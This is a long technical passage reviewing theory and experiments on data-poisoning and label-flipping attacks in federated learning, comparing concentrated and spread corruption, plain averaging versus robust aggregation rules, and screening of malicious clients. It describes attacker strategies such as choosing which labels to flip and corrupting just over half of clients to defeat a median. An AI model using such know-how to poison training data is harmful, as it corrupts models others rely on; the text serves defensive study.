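The result depends on four assumptions. The first two are that ζ² and σ² stay below fixed limits for all parameter values. The third is that gradients change smoothly as the parameters move. The fourth, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss, so that training cannot get stuck before it reaches a best model. Many convex losses and some non-convex ones satisfy this condition, but the loss of a neural network may not. Farhadkhani and colleagues believe that their conclusions hold more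 widely but do not prove it. They also require fewer than half of the clients to be wholly corrupt, because otherwise the error can be arbitrarily large.

They show that the limit is achievable with an algorithm that uses a trimmed mean twice. Each client trims the *b* highest and *b* lowest values from the gradients for its own examples, and the server then trims the *f* highest and *f* lowest from the clients' results. Trimming at the clients works against a data-poisoning attack spread across many clients because they still run the server's software correctly.

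### Two explanations for the same data

The proof that no algorithm can do better relies on data with two possible explanations. A simple version of the proof uses a model with one parameter, θ, and examples that are single numbers. The loss on an example *x* is (θ − *x*)²/2, so the best θ is the average of the honest examples and μ is 1.

Suppose there are ten clients, of which one may be corrupt, and the limit on ζ² is 1. Nine clients hold only zeros and the tenth holds only threes. The tenth client may be corrupt, in which case the right answer is 0. It may instead be honest but unusual, with one of the others corrupt, and then the right answer is 1/3, the average over the nine honest clients. Both explanations satisfy the limit on ζ².

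The server receives the same data either way, so it has to give the same answer. Its safest choice is 1/6, halfway between the two, which has an excess loss of 1/72 (about 0.014) under both explanations. Any other answer does worse under one of them. Collecting more examples from each client would not help, because they would again all be zeros or threes.

The same argument applies to corrupted samples, with examples in place of clients. Suppose every client holds the same ten examples, nine zeros and a three, one of which may be corrupt, and the limit on σ² is 1. The server again can't determine whether the three is corrupt or just unusual, and the lowest excess loss it can guarantee is again 1/72.

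If the corruptible share is smaller, unusual clients or examples can lie further from the rest without exceeding the limit on variation, so the error that corruption adds falls only in proportion to the corruptible share, not to its square.

### Where the order reverses

At a corruption rate of 10% and with μ = 1, the formula gives these costs:

| Variation between clients, ζ² | Variation within clients, σ² | Concentrated attack (10% of clients) | Spread attack (10% of samples) |
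|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The concentrated attack is more harmful than the spread attack if clients differ from one another more than examples within a client do (ζ² > σ²), and less harmful if they differ less.

These figures leave out constant factors, which are not small. The example above shows that at a rate of 10% the concentrated attack can do damage of at least 0.014ζ², and the upper bound for the double-trimming algorithm, after enough training, is about 2.5ζ². For the spread attack, the range is from 0.014σ² to 0.84σ². In the first row of the table, the damage could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to 10 for the concentrated attack and from 0.01 to 0.84 for the spread one. These constants alone guarantee that the concentrated attack is worse only if ζ² is at least about 60 times σ². The reversal point ζ² = σ² is a reasonable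 rule of thumb, but the theorem doesn't prove that the reversal happens exactly there.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated corruption is the stronger threat in practice, because real clients' data often differ a lot. This doesn't quite follow. The damage from spread corruption doesn't depend on ζ², but it may still be greater than the damage from concentrated corruption, since examples within a client also differ a lot.

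For instance, suppose a one-parameter model estimates the share of spam in offices' email, with labels of 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. If half of the offices receive 30% spam and the other half 70%, the variation between offices is 0.04 and the variation within them is 0.21. Although the offices differ considerably, the spread attack is about five times as harmful according to the formula. The two variations are equal only when the two halves receive about 15% and 85% spam.

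At the other extreme, clients may all draw their examples from the same distribution. Their average gradients then still differ by chance, with a squared difference of about σ²/*m*. Putting this in place of ζ² gives a concentrated cost of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m\,\mu}$$

which is *m* times smaller than the cost of a spread attack at the same rate. With 600 examples per client, the difference is a factor of 600. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a similar result for clients that draw a fresh example at every training step. If the clients' distributions are identical, the cost of having some of them corrupted falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

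### Why it helps to know which samples arrived together

This large difference arises because the server knows which samples came from the same client. For example, a hundred offices might each have 100 emails containing a certain phrase, 90% of them spam, and an attacker might flip 10% of all the labels.

About 8,200 of the 10,000 labels in the pool are "spam" whether ten offices flip all their labels or all hundred offices flip a tenth of theirs. A server that used only the pool would estimate the share of spam at 82% in both cases, so it could not tell the attacks apart.

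The two attacks are easy to distinguish by each office's share of spam. In the concentrated attack, ninety offices have about 90% spam and ten have about 10%. Honest offices differ by chance with a standard deviation of only three percentage points, so the ten stand out, and a server that ignores them recovers the right answer. In the spread attack, every office has about 82%, so nothing in the data indicates that the true share is 90%.

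An attacker with ten offices can avoid standing out by flipping fewer labels. If each office flips only 7.5% of its labels, its share of spam falls to 84%, two standard deviations below the honest average. Some honest offices will be that low by chance. But the ten offices now lower the overall average by only 0.6 points. With 10,000 emails per office instead of 100, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large, and the attacker could do only a tenth as much damage unnoticed.

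Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove that this reasoning gives the right rate. They consider sources that each supply a batch of *m* samples with a finite number of possible values. A share *c* of the sources is malicious and can supply anything, even after seeing all the honest batches. Each of the others samples from a distribution that lies within a distance η of the true one. (The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes.) Qiao and Valiant's algorithm recovers the true distribution with an error of the order of

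$$\eta + \frac{c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

They also prove that no algorithm can be right to within η + *c*/√(8*m*) more than half the time, even with infinitely many sources.

Corruption confined to some sources enters through the second term, which shrinks as the batches grow, while slight corruption of every source's data enters through η, which does not shrink. In the example with a hundred offices, the spread attack moves each office's distribution by 0.08, so η is 0.08. For the concentrated attack, η is zero and the lower limit is 0.1/√800, or about 0.0035.

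The proof again uses two explanations for the same data. A malicious share *c* can change the overall mix of batches by at most *c*, so two candidate distributions are indistinguishable only if the batches they produce differ by about *c* or less. Batches of *m* samples from two slightly different distributions differ by roughly √*m* times as much as the distributions themselves. For example, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is nearly impossible to tell from a fair one after a single toss, but much easier after thousands. The server can therefore only confuse distributions that are within about *c*/√*m* of each other.

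The algorithm's proof requires fewer than one source in 900 to be malicious, so it does not cover a 10% attack, although Qiao and Valiant say this requirement can be relaxed slightly. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of possible values, and *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) notes that Qiao and Valiant left finding a fast method as an open problem. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for nearly the same accuracy, with an additional factor of √log(1/*c*). The lower limit is more useful here because it applies to all algorithms and to any malicious share below one half.

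#### Estimating averages

The same contrast appears in work on estimating averages, which is closer to what a server does with gradients. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, combine users who are entirely malicious, a share *c*, with users whose data deviates from the true distribution by an amount α. The best achievable error is of the order of

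$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{mN}} + \sqrt{\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of users and *d* the number of dimensions. The middle term is ordinary sampling error. Larger batches reduce the effect of the malicious users but not the effect of α. With both *c* and α at 0.1 and 1,000 samples per user, the first term is 0.01 and the last is 0.32.

These rates agree with the formula from Farhadkhani and colleagues. Their error is proportional to a squared distance, so √(*c*/*m*) becomes *c*/*m*, the error caused by a concentrated attack on clients with identical distributions. For a single pool in which a share η of the samples is corrupt, *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* gives an optimal error on the order of σ√η, and squaring this gives σ²η, the error caused by a spread attack.

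The cost of concentrated corruption can be lower still if honest data has few extreme values. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, find that the squared error due to malicious batches is of the order of the larger of

$$\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{2-2/v} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c^2}{m}$$

where *v* says how strictly extreme values are limited. At *v* = 2, which only requires a finite variance, the first expression is *c*/*m*, as before. For data with a normal distribution the cost is *c*²/*m*. At a malicious share of 10% and a batch size of 100, this is 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The attacker loses power because an extreme value can no longer pass as an honest one.

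A server could also benefit from knowing which data is likely to be corrupted. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies the case where each sample has its own known probability of corruption. It finds, roughly, that the best estimator may discard the samples with the highest probabilities. In a spread attack, every sample has the same probability, so the server has no reason to discard some samples rather than others.

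### From averages to classifiers

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extends the comparison to learning a classifier. All sources draw examples from the same distribution, and an attacker can then arbitrarily change the data of a fixed share *c* < 1/2 of the sources.

Their learner compares every pair of sources by finding the candidate model whose error rate differs most between the two. If that difference is small, training on either source gives similar results. The learner keeps each source that is close in this sense to at least half of the others, and trains on the kept sources combined. A malicious source can pass this test only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case including it does little harm. The learner doesn't require the number of malicious sources as an input.

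For many common types of model, the excess error of the result is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{hm}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where *h* is the number of honest sources. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data. With a hundred clients of 1,000 examples each, ten of them malicious, both terms are about 0.003 if one ignores constants and logarithms. A client that trained alone on its own 1,000 examples would have an error of the order of 0.03, so honest clients gain from cooperating even though some of the others are malicious.

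Adding more clients does not remove the second term if the malicious share stays the same. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any number of clients, there is a case in which the error exceeds *c*/(8*m*) with a probability of more than 1/20. This lower bound falls faster with *m* than the upper bound does, so the exact rate is still unknown. But the error can approach zero only if each client has more and more data.

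They also prove that the grouping is essential. If a learner merges all the data and then trains on the pool, an attacker can in some cases cause an error of more than

$$\frac{c}{8(1-c)}$$

with a probability of more than 1/20, however many examples each client has. At a malicious share of 10% this is about 1.4%. The attacker in this proof still controls only a fixed set of sources, so the robustness of the other learner doesn't come from the attacker being weaker. It comes from using the information about which samples belong together. FedSGD with every client taking part is equivalent to training on the pool, so this result applies to it directly.

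A spread attack removes the advantage of grouping examples by source. If the attacker changes each example with a probability of 10% regardless of its source, all the sources look alike, and the grouping contains no information about which examples are corrupt. The limits for a single dataset then apply. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li that no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) when an attacker changes a random share α of the examples. For α = 10%, this limit is about 11%, and more data does not reduce it.

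### Attacks between the two extremes

These theorems compare settings where some clients can be wholly corrupted with settings where corruption reaches every client. They are less informative about an attack in which 20% of clients flip 40% of their labels.

The double-trimming algorithm can handle this attack in two ways. The server can treat the malicious 20% of clients as wholly corrupt, which gives an error on the order of 0.2ζ²/μ, or each client can trim as if 40% of its own examples might be bad, which gives an error on the order of 0.4σ²/μ. The smaller of the two is a valid guarantee. With ζ² and σ² both equal to 1, it is 0.2/μ, although the attacker has flipped only 8% of the labels and the formula gives 0.08/μ for either extreme at that rate. This need not mean that the intermediate attack does more damage, because neither approach uses both the fact that only some clients are malicious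 and the fact that most of those clients' labels are still correct.

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) study intermediate attacks in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*. Their attacker controls a share of the parties and can change the data distribution of each by at most a distance *p*. The limits on parties and distance correspond closely to the client share and the flip share. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an attacker can always raise the average error on a chosen test example by an amount proportional to the product of these two limits, as long as the model sometimes gets that example wrong without an attack.

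In their attack, when a controlled party is about to supply an example, the attacker draws a candidate and simulates the rest of the training. The worse the simulated model performs, the more likely the attacker is to keep the candidate. If the attacker rejects it, they draw another. Because the attack only selects examples, it introduces no wrong labels when the honest data has none.

The guaranteed damage is small, roughly half the product of the two shares multiplied by the variance of the outcome between training runs. If the model misclassifies the chosen example in 20% of runs, the variance is 0.16, and an attack with a product of 8% raises the misclassification rate by at least about 0.6 percentage points. If the model misclassifies it in only 1% of runs, the same attack raises the rate by at least about 0.04 points.

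This helps explain how the guaranteed damage can depend only on the product even though the other theorems show a large difference between spread and concentrated attacks. When clients have similar data and plenty of it, a good learner produces nearly the same model every time, so the selection attack can do little damage. The product gives a lower bound on the damage for every split, but a particular split may do far more.

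### Do the bounds apply to flipped labels?

A server that uses plain FedAvg does not get the protection against concentrated attacks described in these theorems, because the theorems assume an algorithm that makes good use of the grouping. In the single-step case, plain averaging does equally badly against both attacks. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that spread attacks did more harm to a perceptron on similar clients, as the formula suggests, but they found the opposite for logistic regression. Neither result directly tests the theory, because the bounds are not about the algorithm used in the experiments.

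Flipped labels are also much milder than worst-case corruption, especially at low rates. In the two-explanation proofs, the attacker's data lies further and further from the rest as the corruptible share shrinks. A flipped label can't do this, because it can only change from one class to another. In the example where 90% of the emails are spam, flipping a random share ℓ of the labels lowers the estimate by 0.8ℓ, and the excess loss is half the square of this:

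| Labels flipped at every office | Actual excess loss | Order of the worst-case cost, ℓσ²/μ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0032 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.000032 | 0.0009 |

The formula's value is too high by a factor of about three at a flip share of 10%, and by a factor of 28 at 1%.

A server may also be able to use the structure of random flips. If every label has a 10% chance of being flipped and the server has that rate, it can correct an observed 82% spam to (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80, or 90%. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies a similar contrast in estimating averages. When the contamination is arbitrary, the error cannot fall below a level proportional to the contaminated share, however large the sample, but it may go to zero when the bad samples are shifted copies of honest ones. In a real label-flipping attack, however, the server is unlikely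 to have either the flip rate or the attacker's rule for choosing new labels.

Even without such knowledge, a classifier can tolerate random label flips below the tipping point. The 11% limit for spread attacks is therefore irrelevant when an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random in otherwise clean data. It is much more relevant when the attacker can choose which labels to flip.

Suppose that 20% of each office's mail comes from one supplier and is either all spam or all legitimate. An attacker who flips the labels on half of these emails at every office changes 10% of all labels. The server then receives equal numbers of both labels for the supplier's emails and cannot determine which is correct. If it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 20% of all mail. This matches another limit that Konstantinov and colleagues cite: an attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt can force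 an error of twice the corrupted share.

A concentrated attack with the same number of flips could not do this. If 10% of the offices flipped every label they had, 90% of the labels on the supplier's emails would still be correct, and even a server that merged all the data would classify them correctly. The spread attack is stronger here because it has access to more offices.

The bound from Farhadkhani and colleagues does not settle what happens in targeted attacks like this one. They consider only untargeted attacks, and they measure error by the average loss over all the honest data, which can hide a failure on one class just as overall accuracy can.

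Their upper bound also holds for Byzantine clients, and they show that allowing for such clients worsens the best guarantee by at most a constant factor if the loss is well behaved. But this result concerns training loss. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that the guarantees for unseen data are significantly worse under Byzantine failures than under data poisoning. A bound on test error that allows for Byzantine clients may therefore be too pessimistic for clients that only flip labels.

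## Plain averaging versus robust aggregation

A server that suspects label flipping can replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. Peng, Li and Ling (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the plain average can still have the better guarantee when honest clients hold very different data. A longer version by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extends the proof to noisier training and adds experiments.

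### How three robust rules combine updates

Peng and colleagues compare the plain average with three robust rules:

- The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each parameter before averaging. Here *f* is the number of malicious clients that the server expects.
- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, such as the result of the previous round. It measures how far each update is from that point, shortens any difference longer than a threshold τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to the reference point.
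- FABA averages all the updates and discards the one farthest from that average. It does this *f* times and then averages the updates that are left.

For example, suppose nine honest clients and one malicious client train a digit classifier, and one of its parameters matters only for recognising sevens. Only one honest client has any sevens. It sends 9 for this parameter and the other eight honest clients send 0, so the honest average is 1. The table shows the server's result if the malicious client sends 2, as it might after flipping some labels, and if it sends 1,000, which it could do only by tampering with the update itself. The server sets *f* to 1, clips once from a reference point of 0, and uses a τ of 3.

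| Malicious client sends | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 100.90 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The value of 1,000 ruins the plain average, while the robust rules stay fairly close to 1. But when the malicious client sends 2, the plain average is by far the closest. The trimmed mean and FABA discard the 9, and centred clipping reduces it to 3, although it came from the only client with any sevens in its data. Krum failed in the same way in the Raspberry Pi experiment, where it always chose an organisation that had data from only two of the four devices.

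### The two error terms

The theorems cover training in which clients with equal amounts of data send the server an update after every gradient step, as in FedSGD. In the conference paper, each client computes its gradient from all its data. In the longer version, each client uses one random example per step and sends a running average of its gradients. Neither version covers FedAvg, where clients take many local steps between updates.

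Write $\bar g$ for the average gradient of the honest clients and $\tilde g$ for the average gradient of the malicious ones. The plain average over all clients is

$$(1-c)\,\bar g + c\,\tilde g = \bar g + c\,(\tilde g - \bar g)$$

Let *A* be the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and $\bar g$. The plain average is then off by at most *cA*.

Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average $\bar g$. Peng and colleagues describe the quality of a robust rule by a number ρ such that the rule's output is at most ρξ away from $\bar g$, whatever the malicious clients send.

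These errors limit how well the model can fit the honest data. Peng and colleagues measure the fit by the squared length of $\bar g$, which is zero at the best model for the honest clients (and, in a neural network, at other points where training can get stuck). After enough steps, it is at most of the order of

$$c^2A^2 \;\text{ for the plain average} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \;\text{ for a robust rule}$$

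They write δ for the client share *c*. The constant factor is 10 in both cases, so the plain average has the better guarantee whenever *cA* is less than ρξ.

The lower bound for mixed corruption was proportional to *c*, and these terms contain *c*², but the two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. The lower bound assumed a limit only on the average variation between clients, so a few honest clients could lie very far out. Here ξ limits the distance of every honest client.

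#### How good a robust rule can be

No robust rule can make ρ arbitrarily small, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Peng and colleagues prove that such a rule exists only if *c* is below 50%, and that

$$\rho \ge \min\left\{\frac{c}{1-2c},\; 1\right\}$$

The proof again uses two explanations for the same data. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest clients all agree, so the output must be exactly 0 by the definition of ρ. If one of the others is malicious instead, the honest average is 1/9, and the farthest honest update is 8/9 away from it. The output is still 0 because the data are the same, so it is off by 1/9, which is an eighth of that distance. Therefore ρ is at least 0.125.

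The plain average gives 0.1 under both explanations. This limit on ρ doesn't apply to it because it is slightly off even when all honest clients agree, so it is not a robust rule in this sense.

The table shows how the guarantees change with the client share. The second column gives the factor that multiplies *A* for the plain average, and the other columns give the ρ that multiplies ξ. The values in the last three columns are calculated for ten clients, using the formulas that Peng and colleagues prove for each rule.

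| Client share *c* | Plain average | Best possible robust rule | FABA | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 1.55 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.19 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 5.95 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1 | No guarantee | 3.10 | 14.70 |

When 10% of clients are corrupted, plain averaging has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have if *A* is below 1.25ξ. When 30% are corrupted, this threshold rises to 2.5ξ. Once ρ reaches 1, a robust rule's output may be as far from the honest clients' average as the most unusual honest update is.

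#### Orders of error and breakdown points

If *A* is at most a constant multiple of ξ, the errors have the following orders. The breakdown point is the share of corrupted clients at which the guarantee fails.

| Rule | Order of error | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $c^2\xi^2/(1-2c)^2$ | 50% |
| Centred clipping | $c\,\xi^2$ | 50% |
| FABA | $c^2\xi^2/(1-3c)^2$ | 33% |
| Plain average | $c^2\xi^2$ | None under label flipping |
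| Lower limit for any rule | $c^2\xi^2$ | |

The lower limit, $c^2\min\{A^2, \xi^2\}/8$, applies to every method whose result doesn't depend on which clients are malicious. The plain average matches this limit up to a constant factor at every client share, so Peng and colleagues call the average order-optimal.

However, the table makes the plain average look better in some ways than the proofs justify. When *c* is small, the trimmed mean and FABA also match the lower limit, so the orders alone don't favour the plain average at a client share of 10%. The plain average has no breakdown point, but this only means that its error stays finite. If 90% of the clients flip all their labels, $c^2A^2$ may still be so large that the model is useless.

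The entry for the trimmed mean is too favourable because it omits a factor that appears in the proof. This factor equals the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 honest clients and a large model, it makes the error bound 1,000 times as large.

The entry for centred clipping is too pessimistic. The proof sets τ to

$$\sqrt{\frac{4(1-c)}{c}}$$

times the distance of the farthest honest update from the honest average, which is six times that distance when *c* is 10%. The rule then never clips an honest update. It clips a malicious one only if that update is more than five times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest one. Otherwise it returns exactly the plain average, even though its bound is 240 times as large when *A* equals ξ. A worse upper bound is therefore no proof of a worse result. In practice the server can't set τ in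 this way, because it doesn't know how far apart the honest updates are.

#### How *A* compares with ξ

The comparison requires *A* to be bounded. Peng and colleagues prove that it is for multinomial logistic regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values. With *K* classes, *A* is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the largest norm of any client's average input, no matter what share of its labels a malicious client flips.

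They also show that ξ is of the same order if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. With ten classes and nine honest clients, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the longest average input. If malicious clients have inputs of similar length, *A* could still be almost eight times ξ, far above the 1.25ξ at which the plain average stops having the best guarantee.

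Measurements fill part of this gap. When each client held one class, Peng and colleagues found that ξ was close to *A* throughout training, for both logistic regression and neural networks. When they divided the data at random, ξ was smaller.

### How the flip share enters

Neither error term contains the flip share *ℓ*, so *ℓ* can affect the guarantees only through *A*. The rest of this part is an inference from the theorems, which Peng and colleagues do not draw.

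If clients have similar data, the difference between a malicious client's expected gradient and an honest one's is proportional to *ℓ*. *A* is then also proportional to *ℓ*, so $c^2A^2$ is proportional to $(c\ell)^2$, the square of the overall flip rate. For the plain average, spread and concentrated attacks with the same overall flip rate therefore have the same bound.

The robust rule's bound, $\rho^2\xi^2$, depends on *c* and does not shrink as *ℓ* falls. At an overall rate of 8%, the smallest possible ρ is 0.33 if 20% of clients flip 40% of their labels and 1 if 40% flip 20%, so the bound is nine times as large in the second case. If 40% of clients flipped 1% of their labels instead of 20%, the plain average's bound would be 400 times smaller, but the robust rule's would stay the same.

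This doesn't mean that robust rules do badly when clients are similar. ξ is then small, and below the breakdown point so is the error. In the extreme case, all honest clients send the same update and all malicious clients send the same poisoned one. A coordinate-wise median returns whichever update is in the majority. The table shows the flip rate that would produce the server's result in pooled training, when attackers flip 30% of all labels:

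| Client share *c* | Flip share *ℓ* | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The median removes the attack if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If 60% are malicious, it makes the attack worse, because the honest clients are the outliers. If all clients flip 30% of their labels, the median has no outliers to discard and gives the same result as the plain average. An attacker facing a median should therefore corrupt just over half of the clients, as in the voting example. Real updates vary, so the change at 50% would be more gradual.

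The inference is weaker when clients have different data. A malicious client's gradient then differs from the honest average even if the client has flipped no labels, so *A* doesn't shrink to zero as *ℓ* does.

### Experiments with one malicious client in ten

In the conference paper, Peng and colleagues tested a multilayer perceptron on MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client flipped each label by the inverse rule with a probability of 0%, 40%, 70% or 100%. The researchers varied the heterogeneity of the clients' data by dividing the images in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. They used four values of its parameter, from 100, which gives every client nearly the same data, to 0.001, which gives clients very different data.

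With the parameter at 0.001, plain averaging was the most accurate rule at all four flip shares. At 0.1, it was the most accurate except when the malicious client flipped all its labels. Peng and colleagues recommend plain averaging when clients' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from flipped labels is no larger than the normal differences between honest clients.

In the longer version, Peng and colleagues repeated the test with six levels of heterogeneity and six flip shares. They published all the accuracies, some of which appear below in per cent. LFighter is a defence against label flipping that groups the clients' gradients and discards the suspicious group.

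| Dirichlet parameter | Flip share *ℓ* | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (similar clients) | 0% | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 (very different clients) | 0% | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
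| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

In the full results, the plain average won at one of the six flip shares when clients were most similar, and at two, three, four, five and then all six as their data became more different. The wins among similar clients mean little, because all the accuracies at a parameter of 5 lie within one percentage point of each other and Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs. The differences in the bottom rows are much too large to dismiss on these grounds.

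When the clients were very different, the trimmed mean was 14 points less accurate than the plain average even with no labels flipped. It lost this accuracy by discarding unusual honest updates, which it does whether or not there is an attack. Flipping 60% of the malicious client's labels lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by only another three points and the plain average's by one.

At moderate heterogeneity (parameter 0.1), plain averaging fell to 83.3% accuracy when the malicious client flipped all its labels, while FABA and LFighter stayed above 94%. When the client flipped 80% of its labels, plain averaging still reached 92.8%. Losing one digit out of ten would lower accuracy by about ten points, so the malicious client may have held most of the examples of one digit. Peng and colleagues do not report accuracy for each digit, which would settle this.

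In further tests, each client held exactly one class. The plain average was again the best rule for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for logistic regression on MNIST, while the trimmed mean failed on the networks. But no honest client had the class that the malicious client mislabelled, so none of the rules could have learned it correctly. The tests therefore mainly compare how well the rules preserve accuracy on the other nine classes.

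In the longer version, logistic regression on randomly divided data gave the opposite result, with the plain average clearly less accurate than the robust rules. This fits the theory, since ξ is small when clients are similar, and a robust rule then loses little accuracy.

### More malicious clients

The experiments above always use one malicious client in ten, so they vary how heavily that client is corrupted but not how many clients are corrupted. As the share of that client's labels that are flipped rises, the overall flip rate also rises, from 0% to about 10%. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of heavier corruption per client from the effect of more flipped labels overall.

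The longer version partly answers this objection by testing two and three malicious clients out of ten. When each client held one class, the plain average was still generally the best rule, and every rule became less accurate as the number of malicious clients rose. But these clients flipped all their labels, and Peng and colleagues did not test two clients that each flip half their labels for comparison with one that flips all of them. Three malicious clients in ten is also just below FABA's breakdown point and well below those of the other two rules, so the tests never reach the range where the median did worst in the idealised example.

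#### Networks without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without a server, in which clients combine their models directly with those of their neighbours. In this setting, a robust rule's error depends on the largest share of malicious clients in any honest client's neighbourhood, while the error of a suitably weighted average depends on the share of malicious clients in the whole network.

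These shares can be very different. When malicious clients make up 10% of the network, an honest client with only two neighbours, one of them malicious, still faces a local share of one third (counting itself), and FABA's guarantee no longer holds. An attacker with a single well-placed client can therefore overwhelm a robust rule in part of the network.

Peng and colleagues tested this in two differently shaped networks of ten clients, one of them malicious, with each client holding images of a single MNIST digit. The weighted average remained accurate in both networks. Five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping, were much less accurate in one network than in the other, and were less accurate than the weighted average there.

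### Stronger attackers

The plain average's guarantee holds only if attackers change nothing but labels, so using it on the strength of these theorems is safe only if every attacker leaves the inputs alone and follows the training procedure. In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is at most twice as long as the example's input vector, so an attacker who can multiply the inputs by 1,000 may be able to multiply the gradient by about as much. An attacker who controls the update itself can set the average to any value. A robust rule protects against both attacks as long as the fraction of malicious clients stays below its breakdown point.

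Robust rules also have trouble with attackers who choose their flips carefully. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their label-selection method against plain averaging, but found that it also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Against these two rules, it did almost as much damage as "Little is Enough", a model-poisoning attack whose updates stay close enough to the honest ones to avoid removal. When Peng and colleagues varied the flip share, the malicious client flipped randomly chosen labels, so those results may not hold for an attacker who picks the most harmful ones.

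## Defences that screen clients and defences that screen labels

Robust aggregation limits how far an unusual client can move the model. A server can also try to identify and exclude malicious clients, or to find the wrong labels and keep the rest of the data. How well either approach works depends heavily on the flip share ℓ, because a client that has flipped most of its labels is much easier to notice than one that has flipped a few.

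### How much a malicious client stands out

Suppose that 1% of all labels are wrong, that each client has 500 examples in ten classes, and that the shared model classifies 95% of honest examples correctly. Each client measures the model's accuracy on its own labels. For an honest client, the result varies by chance with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.0097$$

or about one percentage point.

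A flipped label nearly always counts as an error, because the model's prediction matches it only when the model predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, such a match happens about 0.6% of the time, so the measured accuracy falls by about 0.944ℓ.

| Client share *c* | Flip share *ℓ* | Labels flipped per malicious client | Fall in accuracy | In standard errors | If honest clients also vary by five points |
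|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 18.9 points | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 9.4 points | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2% | 10 | 1.9 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that some honest clients have harder data than others, so the model's true accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of five points. Adding chance variation raises this to 5.1 points.

Suppose the server flags every client more than two standard deviations below the honest average, which includes about 2% of honest clients. Without the extra variation, it catches practically every malicious client in the top row and almost half of those in the bottom row. With the extra variation, it still catches about 96% in the top row, but only 5% in the bottom row. Collecting more data from each client would not solve this, because it would reduce only the chance error.

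In practice, the server has to compare clients with the average of all clients, and the malicious ones lower that average. A malicious client's distance below it is

$$0.944\,(1-c)\,\ell = 0.944\,(\ell - r)$$

A client therefore stands out only by the amount its flip share exceeds the overall flip rate. If every client flips 1% of its labels, the distance is zero.

### Accuracy reports from clients

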